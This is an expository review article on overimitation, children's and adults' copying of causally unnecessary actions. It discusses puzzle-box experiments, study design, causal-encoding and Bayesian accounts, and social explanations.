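# Overimitation and the ritual stance: why people copy unnecessary actions, and what an observer should infer from them

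## What overimitation is and how it is tested

Overimitation is the copying of actions that the copier could see are unnecessary for the goal at hand. For example, a child watches an adult slide back a bolt on a transparent box and poke a rod at a barrier, neither of which does anything, before opening a small door to reach the prize. On her turn, the child slides the bolt and pokes the barrier too. Adults often do the same. Psychologists disagree about why. The copier may wrongly think that the extra step works, want to be like the person who performed it, take it for the proper way to do the thing, or treat it as something close to a ritual. The answer matters to any person or machine trying to learn what people want by watching what they do. The psychologists Lyons, Young and Keil coined the word in 2007, two years after the experiment that set off the research.

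### Horner and Whiten's puzzle box

For *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two plastic boxes, one clear and one opaque but otherwise identical, each about 20 centimetres on a side. A bolt covered a hole in the top, and a small door covered a hole in the front. Behind the door, a sloping tube held the prize, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. A barrier beneath the top hole kept anything inserted there from reaching the tube.

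The demonstrator (the person whose actions the participant watches) hit the bolt three times, pushed or dragged it out of the way, and put a metal rod into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. Then she opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the prize. Nothing she did on the top of the box helped her get the prize. Participants could see the rod stop at the barrier when the box was clear, but not when it was opaque.

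The participants were twelve young wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda and sixteen Scottish nursery children aged 3 and 4. Each saw three demonstrations before a first attempt, and one more before each of two further attempts. Half of them started with the opaque box and then moved to the clear one, and the other half went the opposite way. Horner and Whiten then asked what share of all the rod insertions went into the useless top hole. The medians were these:

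| | Opaque box first, then clear | Clear box first, then opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59%, then 6% | 0%, then 8% |
| Children | 71%, then 80% | 75%, then 80% |

The chimpanzees poked at the top of the opaque box, where they could not see what this did, and mostly stopped once they had the clear box. Those that began with the clear box went on ignoring the top when the opaque one replaced it, apparently carrying over what they had learned. The children poked at the top of both boxes, whichever came first. Almost all of them also moved the bolt the way they had seen it moved, by pushing or dragging.

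The chimpanzees may have understood that the top hole was a dead end, or they may just have lost interest in it. To help tell which, Horner and Whiten gave them two further tests. In one, the animals chose between a rake that would touch a piece of food and a rake that would miss it. The median score was 80% correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the other, a clear panel blocked one of two pieces of food, and the median was 75%. So these animals knew that a tool has to reach its target and that a see-through barrier stops it. Horner and Whiten didn't give the children these tests, relying instead on earlier work showing that children of this age reason well enough about physical causes. That is probably right, but it leaves a small gap in the evidence.

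Tennie (2010) questioned the chimpanzee result. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so they may have learned from the demonstrator where to act and supplied the action themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that they imitated the demonstrator with the opaque box, but it does not affect the finding that children kept up the useless steps with a clear box. The study was small, though, with six chimpanzees or eight children in each order, and whether children can see inside the box does affect their copying at some ages. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, Burdett and colleagues (2018) gave 4- to 7-year-olds an opaque or a transparent box and found more copying with the opaque one, but only among the 6- and 7-year-olds.

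### Imitation, emulation and two kinds of opacity

Horner and Whiten described the chimpanzees' change of method as a switch from imitation, which is copying how someone did a thing, to emulation, which is bringing about the same result without copying the method. A child who sees the sticker come out of the front hole and goes straight to the door is emulating, while a child who starts with the bolt is imitating. Emulation takes some understanding of cause and effect, because the emulator has to find her own way to the result, and imitation takes much less. Horner and Whiten therefore expected copying to fall once the box's workings were visible, and among the chimpanzees it did.

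Writers on imitation and writers on ritual use the word "opaque" differently. An opaque puzzle box has a hidden mechanism, and a window in the side would reveal what the rod does inside. Writers on ritual use the word for an action that has no physical explanation even in principle, which is usually called causal opacity. In an experiment by Clegg and Legare (2016), for example, the demonstrator touched each bead to her forehead before threading it onto a necklace, with nothing hidden from view. When a mechanism is hidden, it is sensible to copy everything, since any step might be the one that works. Causal opacity gives no such reason, so people who copy anyway must have some other purpose or be acting on a mistake.

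### The definition and its borders

*'Over-imitation'*, a 2019 review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues that tabulates 54 studies, defines overimitation as "imitation of perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of the demonstrated sequence. An action here is deliberate and directed at a goal, so a step that the demonstrator fumbles does not count. Children mostly leave such steps out. In Gardiner, Greif and Bjorklund (2011), they copied a useless step less when the demonstrator marked it with "whoops" than when she said "there". The prefix "over" means that children do more than the goal requires, though some readers have taken it to mean that they do more than they saw.

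The definition requires the copied actions to be perceivably unnecessary. A child who copies every step on the opaque box is not overimitating, because she cannot tell which steps matter. She is learning how an object works, and copying everything is a sound way to do that. So half of the children's data in the 2005 experiment, which made overimitation famous, doesn't count as overimitation. Some researchers have used "overimitation" more broadly, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those from clear boxes.

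Judging what a child can perceive is harder than the definition suggests. Some experimenters use wooden boxes and have the demonstrator tap on the outside, assuming anyone can see that tapping does not open a latch. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who has grown up with touchscreens and voice commands may reasonably think it does. The same worry applies to the clear box, since a child might think that a bolt on the outside works something inside, much as a remote control does.

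Children also copy odd methods that do work. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp with her head. Infants tended to use their own heads if her hands had been free, but not if her hands had been busy holding something. Psychologists call this rational imitation, because the infants seem to copy the strange method only when the adult could have used her hands. It is not overimitation, since the head does switch on the lamp. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) centre their review, *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, on the puzzle of why infants copy selectively and efficiently while older children and adults reproduce steps that achieve nothing. Copying unnecessary actions and copying inefficient methods may have related roots, since Yu and Kushnir (2016) found that preschoolers who did more of one also did more of the other.

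A child may also copy a demonstrator who uses a stick where a finger would be easier. The stick is inefficient but does get the job done, and Hoehl and colleagues also exclude this kind of copying from overimitation. They suggest "faithful imitation" as an umbrella term for all such high-fidelity copying. The distinction matters when comparing studies. Over and Carpenter (2009), for instance, gave each child a single score that added together the choice of tool, one useless action and the steps that turned on a light. Only the useless action is overimitation in the strict sense, so readers can't tell from the total how much overimitation occurred.

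### How a study is built

In the standard study, a participant watches at least one demonstrator perform necessary and unnecessary actions on an object, then gets a turn, alone or with others present. The experimenter compares the participant's actions with those of people who saw no demonstration. Almost every choice in this design affects how often participants copy the unnecessary actions.

How much children copy depends partly on how the actions are demonstrated. McGuigan and colleagues (2007) found that 5-year-olds copied as much from a video as from a live adult, whereas 3-year-olds copied the useless steps only from the live adult. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) found that video roughly halved copying among children aged 5 to 8. Even very young children can copy from video, however. When Speidel (2021) showed 2.5- to 5-year-olds filmed demonstrations on a new puzzle box, they performed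 the target actions well above baseline, the older children more than the younger. The location of the useless step also matters. Taniguchi and Sanefuji (2017) found that children copied a tap on the apparatus more often than a tap on the demonstrator's own body.

The experimenter's wording has a large effect on how much children copy. Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan (2016) told some children "I will show you how to get the toy out" and others "I will show you one way to get the toy out". The first group copied more. After the demonstration, children copied most when the experimenter said "Now it's your turn", slightly less when the experimenter added that they could get the toy out however they wanted, and least when they were told to skip some of the actions because they were silly.

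The baseline is the rate at which people who saw no demonstration perform the unnecessary action. Some children will push a lever on a strange box whatever they have seen, and without a baseline an experimenter may take this for copying. Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) found that children in one condition performed more useless actions than children in another, but the higher rate did not differ reliably from baseline, so they concluded that neither condition had produced overimitation. Horner and Whiten had no group without a demonstration, but they showed some children how to push the bolt and others how to drag it. Children who were only playing with the bolt would not have matched the version they saw so closely.

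Scoring is less visible to readers but can matter just as much. Suppose the demonstrator removes two bolts, pokes the barrier three times and then puts the rod once into the front hole. A child removes both bolts, pokes once and gets the prize. Whiten and colleagues, in a study described below, give one point for the bolts and one for the poking, so she scores 2 out of 2. McGuigan and Burgess (2017) count each matching action up to the number the demonstrator performed, so she scores 3 out of 5. Horner and Whiten's proportional score gives her one half and would give a perfect copy three quarters. The children in the 2005 experiment had medians between 71% and 80%, close to the score for a perfect copy, though the proportional score leaves out the bolts. Berl and Hewlett (2015) ran several scoring systems over the same data and favoured proportional ones because they allow comparison between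 studies with different tasks, but no common standard has followed.

Finally, studies differ in whether the experimenter stays in the room. In pilot work, Horner and Whiten found that children took the game to be about copying and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, the demonstrator therefore told each child that they could do whatever they thought necessary and that nobody would see them, then left while a hidden camera recorded. Other experimenters stay and watch, or pretend to be busy.

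Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, in *Are you watching me?*, compared these arrangements in one experiment. Eighty-six children aged 4 to 11 opened simple transparent boxes after a demonstration that included one useless step, and the experimenter asked them to be as quick as they could. Over four boxes, the children she watched copied the useless step 2.77 times on average, as did the children she left alone. Those she turned her back on averaged 1.83.

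Children copied less when the experimenter's back was turned than when they were alone, which would be surprising if copying were simply a display for an audience. Marsh and colleagues offer two explanations. Children left alone may not be sure that nobody can see them, whereas they can tell that an experimenter with a turned back isn't watching. Or they may take the turned back as a snub and then care less about doing as the adult did. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and its estimates are imprecise. The odds of copying were 7.8 times higher with a watching experimenter than with a turned back, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 51. Because being alone and facing a turned back are different situations, studies that use one should not be pooled with studies that use the other, even though the experimenter is not watching in either. Marsh and colleagues also added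 nonfunctional buttons, switches and decorations to some of the boxes. Children copied a little more on these (1.31 times out of 2, against 1.13 on plain ones) and were worse at telling the useful step from the useless one. So children may be unsure which steps matter even on a transparent box if it looks unfamiliar.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that involve getting something out of a box. Pauen and Bach (2025), in *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children*, tested whether the effect extends to other kinds of task. They asked 148 children to get a cookie from a transparent container, colour a picture with crayons, and build a tower from packets of paper tissues. Eighty children first watched an adult do something senseless in each task, 28 formed a baseline group, and 40 did the tasks in a different order as a check. *Imitation following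 non-functional, non-normative and counter-intuitive action demonstrations*, a conference abstract by Bach, seems to report the same experiment. It describes an adult who coloured an apple blue, and who said she wanted a high tower but then laid the packets side by side.

In all three tasks, children who had watched performed the senseless actions more than the baseline group did, but the rates varied widely. According to Bach, copying was highest with the cookie jar and increased there with age, while younger children copied more with the picture and the tower. Only the cookie jar fits the strict definition. A blue apple is not a superfluous step in making a picture, and laying packets flat defeats the stated goal instead of just delaying it. That may be why the age trends differ. Older children have firmer ideas about the colour of apples and what makes a tower tall, and those ideas could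 make them less inclined to copy. With the jar, copying takes a few extra seconds and they still get the cookie. This is a guess, since the experiment was not designed to test it, but it suggests caution about any single statement of how much children of a given age overimitate.

### Whether the effect is an artefact of being tested

Children in these studies may copy unnecessary actions only to be polite, a possibility that Hoehl and colleagues take seriously. A child knows that something special is going on when an unfamiliar adult carefully shows her an odd sequence of actions, often more than once, and then hands her the object. She may conclude that the adult wants to see whether she was paying attention, and that an exact copy is the best proof. The setting is also playful, wasting time has no bad consequences, and games tend to have rules. Any of these factors could inflate the rate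 of overimitation.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tried to test people without their knowing it. They put the clear puzzle box among the interactive exhibits in a science area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came to the neighbouring exhibit, an experimenter posing as another visitor went up to the box. She pulled out the bolt, poked the rod several times into the top hole, opened the front door, took out a laminated note, laughed at it, put everything back and wandered off. A second experimenter watched from behind a video display. The two explained themselves and asked permission to use the data only after the visitor had taken out the note. Visitors in the control group found the box without having seen anyone use it.

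Of the 100 people who had seen the woman's demonstration, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not. The pattern was the same for children of 4 to 9, children of 10 to 15 and adults, and 78 of the 84 took the bolt out the way they had seen it done. All 221 said they had not known they were in an experiment. The two experimenters knew who had seen the demonstration, and they memorized each visitor's actions and wrote them down afterwards. Some visitors ended up in the control group because they reached the box before the woman could start. Neither problem seems likely to have produced a gap as large as 84% against 15%.

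Whiten and colleagues conclude that people copy without instruction or social pressure, probably because they assume that a stranger's way of doing something is a good guide to what works. Their evidence against a wish to satisfy the experimenter is stronger than their evidence for that explanation. Because the box stood in a row of games, a visitor could well have supposed that the bolt was part of the game.

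In *Watch me* (Bach and Pauen, 2026), 160 German children aged 4 and 5 watched either an unfamiliar experimenter in the laboratory or their own caregiver at home open a cookie jar with some unnecessary steps added. The setting alone made no reliable difference to how much they copied. Telling the children that this was how it should be done increased copying in the laboratory but had no effect at home. The laboratory therefore seems to make children more responsive to hints about what the adult expects, but it does not create overimitation.

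McGuigan and Robertson (2015), in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, found that copying did depend on company. Children watched two others open a puzzle box, one efficiently and one with useless steps, then took a turn while one of the two stayed in the room. They almost always used the efficient method, whichever child had stayed. After seeing more children perform the useless steps, they began to perform them too. They dropped the steps again when they had a last turn in private, after the experimenter had said the study was over. McGuigan and Robertson attributed the copying in the middle phase to conformity with a majority. Lyons and colleagues (2007) had reported the opposite, finding that children kept copying an adult after the experiment had supposedly ended.

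Much of the conflict between these results may come from what participants had already tried. McGuigan and Robertson's children had opened the box without the extra steps before they were left alone, so they knew from experience that it would open. The zoo visitors had seen one person do it one way and had never tried anything else.

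## Copying because the step is thought to work

The simplest explanation of overimitation is that the copier misunderstands how the object works. A child who slides the bolt before opening the door may believe that the sticker won't come out unless the bolt moves first. In that case she is trying to get the sticker as well as she can, and her only mistake is a false belief about the box.

*The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) turned this idea into a hypothesis called automatic causal encoding. It proposes that when a child watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, she automatically comes to believe that each deliberate action is needed to make the object work, even when she can see that the action achieves nothing.

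Inferring how a device works from an adult's deliberate handling of it would usually serve children well, because that handling is good evidence and children often can't see the workings themselves. Adults do this on purpose when they watch a colleague operate an unfamiliar machine. Lyons and colleagues suggested that children can't help doing it, and so form a false belief about how a device works whenever an adult does something pointless with it.

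The hypothesis predicts that a child who believes the useless step is necessary will copy it even when she is told to do only what is necessary, hurried, or left alone. Lyons and colleagues thought that copying from habit, or to play along with the adult, would be much easier to stop. The hypothesis also implies that a child should not copy a step as causally necessary if she can't believe that it could affect the result.

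### Trying to stop children from copying

Lyons and colleagues began by training 63 children aged 3 to 5 to spot useless actions. An experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of eight familiar transparent containers, usually adding a pointless step, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he "had to do" and which were silly. He praised right answers and, except on the last two containers, corrected wrong ones.

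He then brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a toy turtle inside, and took the turtle out using both useful and useless actions. He told the child that she could get it out however she wanted, and left the room. Each child tried two of three such objects: a box with a removable bolt, a cage with a basket that turned, and a dome. A baseline group of 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the objects.

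Few of the baseline children operated the useless parts, so the objects were not too hard to work out. Many more of the children who had watched the demonstrator operated them. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds that a child who had watched used the useless part, divided by the odds for a baseline child. It also gives the results of two follow-up tests.

| Object | Straight after training | After the study had supposedly ended | New children, explicitly warned |
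|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 147.0 | Fell, to 6.9 | No reliable difference from first test |
| Cage | 21.9 | No reliable change | Not tested |
| Dome | 5.1 | No reliable change | No reliable difference from first test |

Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the others. They could recognise a pointless tap on a jar, but did not apply this skill to the new objects.

The children did not copy every detail, though. The experimenter turned the basket in the cage by a handle on top or by one on the side, and the top handle made the job harder. Of the children who saw him use the top handle and went on to turn the basket, 78% found an easier way to do it. Lyons and colleagues took this as support for their view. Children who save effort where they can, yet still turn the basket, presumably think that turning it matters. But a child who thinks that turning the basket is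 part of the proper procedure could also choose the easier handle, so the result doesn't show whether the children's belief was causal or social.

In the first follow-up, the experimenter told each child that the study was over and gave her a prize, so that what came next would not seem like part of an experiment. Then he pretended to remember that his assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, said he was in a hurry, and asked the child to check. With nobody watching, children still operated the useless parts of the cage and the dome about as often as before. They operated the useless parts of the box much less often than before, but still four times as often as the baseline group.

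Lyons and colleagues called this robust, and it is hard to explain as a performance for the experimenter. But their explanation doesn't easily account for the drop on the box, which had shown by far the largest effect. A child who believed that the bolt had to come out should have taken it out even when she was in a hurry. She may have forgotten the demonstration, which she had seen only once, but that doesn't explain why the drop was so much clearer on the box than on the other objects.

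In the other follow-up, the experimenter warned 29 new children before he opened the box or the dome. He said he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told them to leave out any such action. Before he left, he reminded them to do only what they had to. They still copied the unnecessary actions about as often as the children in the first test. But only about fifteen children tried each object, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in copying. Warnings do sometimes reduce copying, as Moraru and colleagues found.

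The last experiment tested the limit of this copying with an object that Lyons and colleagues called the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter did something useless to one half and then took the turtle out of the other. Some children saw this done with the halves joined, and others with the halves apart. Even infants seem to expect that one object can't move another without touching it, so a child who saw the halves apart would be unlikely to think that handling one could free the turtle from the other.

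Children copied the useless action much more when a connector joined the halves (odds ratio 5.3). When the halves were apart, children did not copy it reliably more often than a baseline group performed it. If children copied out of curiosity, or a general wish to do as the adult did, removing the connector should have made no difference. The sample was the same 29 children who later received the warning, and the difference between the two versions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

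Hoehl and colleagues agree that social motives alone do not easily explain the Igloo result, but they point out that the children in that study were by themselves. In later studies where the experimenter stayed in the room, sometimes using language about how things ought to be done, children did copy actions with no physical connection to the reward. So children sometimes copy an action that plainly can't work, though they may need more of a social reason to do so.

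### The race against the orangutan

In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (2011), Lyons and four colleagues applied another kind of pressure by having children race an orangutan puppet to get a reward out. The children stuck to the demonstrated method, including its useless steps, and lost repeatedly. The paper also showed that children left out useless actions that the adult seemed to perform by accident. Automatic causal encoding implies this result because it covers only deliberate actions.

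Lyons and colleagues concluded that children copy unnecessary actions even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, but the only disadvantage was losing a game against a puppet. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children were playing fair, because they took the demonstrated method as a rule that everyone, including the puppet, ought to follow. If so, their copying does not show that they thought the unnecessary actions helped, just as staying in her lane during a race does not show that a runner thinks the lane helps her run.

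Most of these tests show that copying is hard to stop. Lyons and colleagues infer that it comes from a false belief that the step works, because they expect social motives to give way under pressure. But people often keep to rules when they are alone and in a hurry. The Igloo is better evidence for a causal account than the race or the warning, because the experimenter changed only whether the step could have worked.

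### Copy everything, refine later

A child could also copy a step because she thinks it might work, without believing that it does. Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini proposed in 2005 that copying an adult's deliberate actions is a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes fails. Burdett and colleagues describe it as a "copy-all, refine later" strategy, in which the child does everything she saw, gets the result, and then drops steps as she learns more.

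This is a milder claim than automatic causal encoding, because the child can be unsure about a step, know that she is unsure, and change her mind. It also fits Kenward's interviews, in which many 5-year-olds who planned to copy a useless step said they didn't know why. Unlike automatic causal encoding, it doesn't predict that children will ignore a direct instruction to skip unnecessary steps.

Preparing bitter cassava is the standard example of a procedure worth copying in full because people can't see how it works. The starchy root releases cyanide when people eat it without proper preparation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate fibre, starch and liquid, then boil the liquid into a drink and leave the solids for two more days before baking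 them.

A cook who wanted to save time could just boil the cassava roots. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate poisoning, so the shortcut would seem to work. The remaining cyanide causes goitre or nerve damage over years, and few people would trace the illness to a skipped step. When the Portuguese took cassava to Africa, they did not always bring the South American methods of processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

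Someone learning to prepare cassava from a Tukanoan cook can't tell by looking which steps matter, and the cook very likely can't either, so the learner's safest course is to copy every step. This supports the first half of "copy all, refine later" but not the second. Refining works when leaving out a step quickly shows whether it mattered. A learner can test a puzzle box this way in seconds, but a cook who relies on taste to decide which cassava steps to drop can poison her family.

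Every cassava step is necessary, so copying them all is not overimitation. The example explains why people might have a general habit of copying faithfully and apply it even to a clear plastic box, but it doesn't show that they do. Such a habit should make children copy more when they can't see inside the box, though Burdett and colleagues found this only among the older children they tested.

### Working out which steps matter

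A learner who sees several demonstrations can do better than copying everything. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) give the example of someone who wipes her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. After seeing this once, a child might think that wiping is part of making a sandwich. After seeing several sandwiches made, the child may notice that the person always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands. Most earlier studies of overimitation had shown children a single demonstration, so the children could not notice such a pattern.

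Buchsbaum and colleagues built a Bayesian model, which gives each possible explanation a starting probability and updates it on the evidence. Suppose an adult performs actions A, B and C on a toy and it plays music, then performs D, B and C and it plays again. The model assumes that the music is triggered by either the whole sequence or a final part of it, so the candidates are ABC, DBC, BC and C.

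More than one of these may work, so a hypothesis, h, is a set of working sequences. The four candidates can form sixteen sets, including the empty one. Of these, thirteen explain why both demonstrations succeeded. Any set containing BC or C will do, which makes twelve, and so will the set containing just ABC and DBC. The rule for updating is

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

where d is what the learner saw and p(h) is how likely she thought h was beforehand. The term p(d | h) is 1 if h fits everything she saw, and 0 otherwise. If she starts with no preference, she ends up giving each of the thirteen sets a probability of 1/13.

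The model then picks a hypothesis according to its probability, and picks one of that hypothesis's sequences at random. This gives BC and C about 29% each (the paper prints 0.28) and ABC and DBC about 21% each. The two most likely choices, BC and C, are therefore sequences the learner has never seen performed on their own. If the toy had stayed silent after DBC, only ABC would have remained possible, and the learner should copy all of it.

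The thirteen sets also show why copying everything is safe. ABC makes music under all thirteen, because it did make music. BC alone works under twelve, and C alone under eight. A learner who only wants music and doesn't mind some extra effort has no reason to leave anything out.

Real learners probably do start with preferences, and Buchsbaum and colleagues allowed for two. One is that only a few sequences will work. The other is that longer sequences are likelier to be causes, because adults don't usually waste effort. The prior probability that a sequence with |a| actions works is

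1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−β(|a| − 2)))

where a low p means that the learner expects few working sequences, and a high β means that she expects long ones. The values that best fitted children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. They give a three-action sequence a prior probability of about 31%, a two-action sequence 10% and a single action 3%.

With these values, a learner who sees ABC succeed once chooses all three actions about 74% of the time. If the learner then sees DBC succeed too, BC becomes the most likely choice at 34%, with ABC and DBC at 28% each and C at 9%. Children in an ordinary overimitation study are like the learner who has seen only ABC. On this model, they copy the extra step because they assume the adult had a reason for it, and they have seen nothing that counts against that.

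### Ignorant demonstrators and teachers

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the model on 81 preschoolers with a toy that played music. The experimenter said she hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, twice each. In one condition, the sequence ABC succeeded both times and two other sequences failed. In another, every sequence ending in BC succeeded and the rest failed. In a third, all the sequences succeeded, so C alone seemed to be enough.

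Another 27 children saw the evidence that favoured BC, but this time the experimenter acted as a teacher. She said she would show them how the toy worked, and behaved as if she expected each result. The table shows how many children gave each response on their turn.

| What the child saw | All three actions | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC succeeds, others fail | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
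| Sequences ending in BC succeed | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| All sequences succeed | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Sequences ending in BC succeed, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children shortened the three-action sequence to BC when the evidence favoured BC, and eight shortened it to C when C seemed to be enough. None of them had seen the short version on its own. A child who assumed every deliberate action was necessary would have performed all three actions in every condition.

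When the experimenter posed as a teacher, nobody cut the sequence down. The model can explain this if the learner also considers why the demonstrator chose these actions. An ignorant person tries things more or less at random, whereas a helpful teacher picks the demonstration most likely to lead the learner to the truth. If BC were enough, a good teacher would have shown only BC, so her always performing three actions suggests that all three matter. It is therefore reasonable to infer from a teacher's behaviour that the extra step is needed, and to copy it, though the inference is mistaken if the teacher is careless or is an experimenter playing a part.

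The model fit the children's behavior closely, with a correlation of 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 when the teacher was added, without any change to p or β. These figures are less impressive than they look because they compare only a handful of proportions and leave out the children who did something else, who were almost half of those the teacher taught. Children were also not randomly assigned to the teacher or the ignorant adult, since the two were tested in separate experiments.

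Burdett and colleagues found something similar with the puzzle boxes from Horner and Whiten's experiment. Each child saw one adult use the efficient method and another add useless steps. Some children first watched the experimenter teach the useless steps to the second adult. The 6- and 7-year-olds who saw this lesson copied more of the useless steps than those who didn't, even though they had also watched someone succeed without them. The lesson did not increase copying among 4- and 5-year-olds.

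The model shows that copying pointless actions can be a sensible response to limited evidence. The toy's mechanism was hidden (the experimenters started the music by remote control), so the children could not see that any action was useless. The model would explain overimitation in the strict sense, such as copying on a clear box, only if children also gave real weight to the possibility that the bolt does something, despite what they can see.

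In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues showed 39 children aged 3 to 5 and 21 capuchin monkeys two actions followed by a reward. They varied how plausible it was that an action mattered and how deliberate the demonstrator seemed. They concluded that children use both kinds of information to decide what to copy, while the monkeys don't.

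### Copying a step and calling it silly

If children copy a step because they think it works, those who copy it should be less likely to call it pointless than those who don't. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested this in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* with 94 children aged 5 to 8, using tasks that involved no mechanisms. The children had to take toy animals out of simple transparent boxes, build a tower of three blocks and fold a paper fan. The demonstrator added a useless hand movement, such as stroking the lid twice. An experimenter asked the children to be as quick as possible.

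Sixty-two percent of the children copied at least one useless movement. Afterwards each child watched the separate actions again and rated them on a five-point scale from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly). On average they rated the useless movements 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. This gap was larger when children had copied the useless movement than when they had left it out.

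The link between copying a step and calling it silly was weak. For each extra point of difference between the two ratings, the odds of copying were about 15% higher, and the result was only just significant. The children gave their ratings after the copying, so doing a movement may have made it seem sillier to them. But if the causal account were right, there should be a clear link in the opposite direction, and there was no sign of one.

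Older children also distinguished sensible from silly actions more clearly, yet they copied more. If overimitation came from confusion about how things work, it should fade as children come to understand them better. Marsh and colleagues note that the experiments supporting automatic causal encoding used children under five, and suggest that causal reasoning may dominate at that age and social motives later. Their own data can't rule out this possibility.

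One result from Marsh and colleagues allows for some causal thinking even in school-age children. They expected children to copy the useless movement more when the demonstrator looked up and made eye contact just before it, but the older children copied it less. They suggest that the look may have drawn attention to the movement, so that the children noticed it was pointless. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they offer others.

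### Knowing an efficient way first

In *Contrasting Social and Cognitive Accounts on Overimitation*, Schleihauf, Graetz and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with a total of 100 5-year-olds, varying what the children knew about the task. In the first, the children could always see the reward and that the useless actions did not affect it. They still copied those actions while alone in the room, and continued to do so after another demonstration that left them out.

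When the order was reversed and children saw the efficient method first, they performed no useless actions, while children who had seen no demonstration performed some. After a different adult then demonstrated the useless actions, some children copied one or two of them, but the overall rate stayed at baseline.

Neither result fits automatic causal encoding well. The children who could see the reward could also learn that the useless actions did nothing. Under the hypothesis, those who already knew the efficient method should have encoded the extra actions as necessary when they watched an adult deliberately perform them. Lyons and colleagues could reply that the hypothesis covers only unfamiliar objects, and that the object was familiar by then. This would save the hypothesis, but it would also mean that one efficient demonstration is enough to stop automatic encoding.

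The results are also hard to explain on a purely social account. If children copy to please the demonstrator or to follow a rule, it is unclear why a second adult's useless actions had so little effect on children who already knew a shorter way. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children infer the point of the task from the first demonstration. If it is efficient, they take the point to be getting the reward, and if it is full of obviously useless actions, they take the point to be doing the task in a particular way. Alternatively, people may just stick to the first method that worked for them, which would explain the results for both orders of demonstration without any assumption about motives.

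Children who know an efficient method sometimes still copy unnecessary steps. Speidel showed preschoolers a film of an efficient two-step method, which they imitated. When a second film added two irrelevant steps on the same box, they copied those too. The youngest were two and a half, so age may explain some of the difference from Schleihauf's 5-year-olds. In an experiment by Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013), 5-year-olds who had explored a box themselves were less likely to later adopt useless steps than those who had learned a method from a puppet. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) concludes from the wider literature that familiarity with the apparatus does not eliminate overimitation. Knowing how the box works seems to reduce overimitation in many settings, but by very different amounts.

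### What remains of the causal account

Automatic causal encoding can't be the general explanation of overimitation, because too many children copy steps that they call silly or have seen have no effect on a visible reward. Children have even copied useless actions that the demonstrator performed after reaching the goal.

But children's beliefs about causes affect how much they copy. With nobody watching, they mostly leave out actions that could not touch the reward, as with the separated Igloo. When Hoehl and colleagues tested 5-year-olds alone in 2014, the children were least likely to copy clapping and tapping a tool on the hand, and more likely to copy pushing a lever or a button on the box. Marsh (2019) found that children also copy more on unfamiliar boxes than on familiar ones.

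Some of what experimenters count as overimitation may come from uncertainty about how the object works. In many studies the demonstrator uses the same tool for the useless step and the useful one, as Horner and Whiten's demonstrator did with the rod. Children who see the tool work at the front of the box may think it likely to do something at the top as well. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that this does increase copying, and so does having already failed at the task. Both effects make sense if children copy more when they are less sure what works, but neither factor would matter much if they were only trying to please the demonstrator.

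The milder view is better supported than the stronger one, because doubt about how an object works makes copying more likely, particularly with new objects and perhaps in children under five, but children can copy without any such doubt. The doctoral thesis *Why do we imitate nonsense?* reaches a similar position from three studies, arguing that neither false causal beliefs nor social motives alone explain overimitation and that people overimitate in two different modes.

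*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* suggests one way the two might fit together. At first, children copied unkind demonstrators as much as kind ones, but once they knew there was more than one way to do the task, they preferred to follow the kind ones.

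## Copying to get on with people

A child who knows that a step does nothing may still copy it because of who performed it. According to the affiliation account of overimitation, she copies to be like the demonstrator, or so that the demonstrator will like her. Adults do something similar when they pick up a friend's turns of phrase.

Copying out of obedience or to follow a norm can look the same as copying for affiliation. An obedient child copies because she thinks the adult wants her to and may be displeased if she doesn't. A norm-following child copies because she thinks the steps are the right way for anyone to open this box. These motives lead children to act differently when circumstances change. The obedient child can stop once nobody will find out. The norm-follower should keep copying no matter who taught her, and may object when someone else leaves a step out. A child who copies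 for affiliation should care a good deal about who the demonstrator is and how that person behaves.

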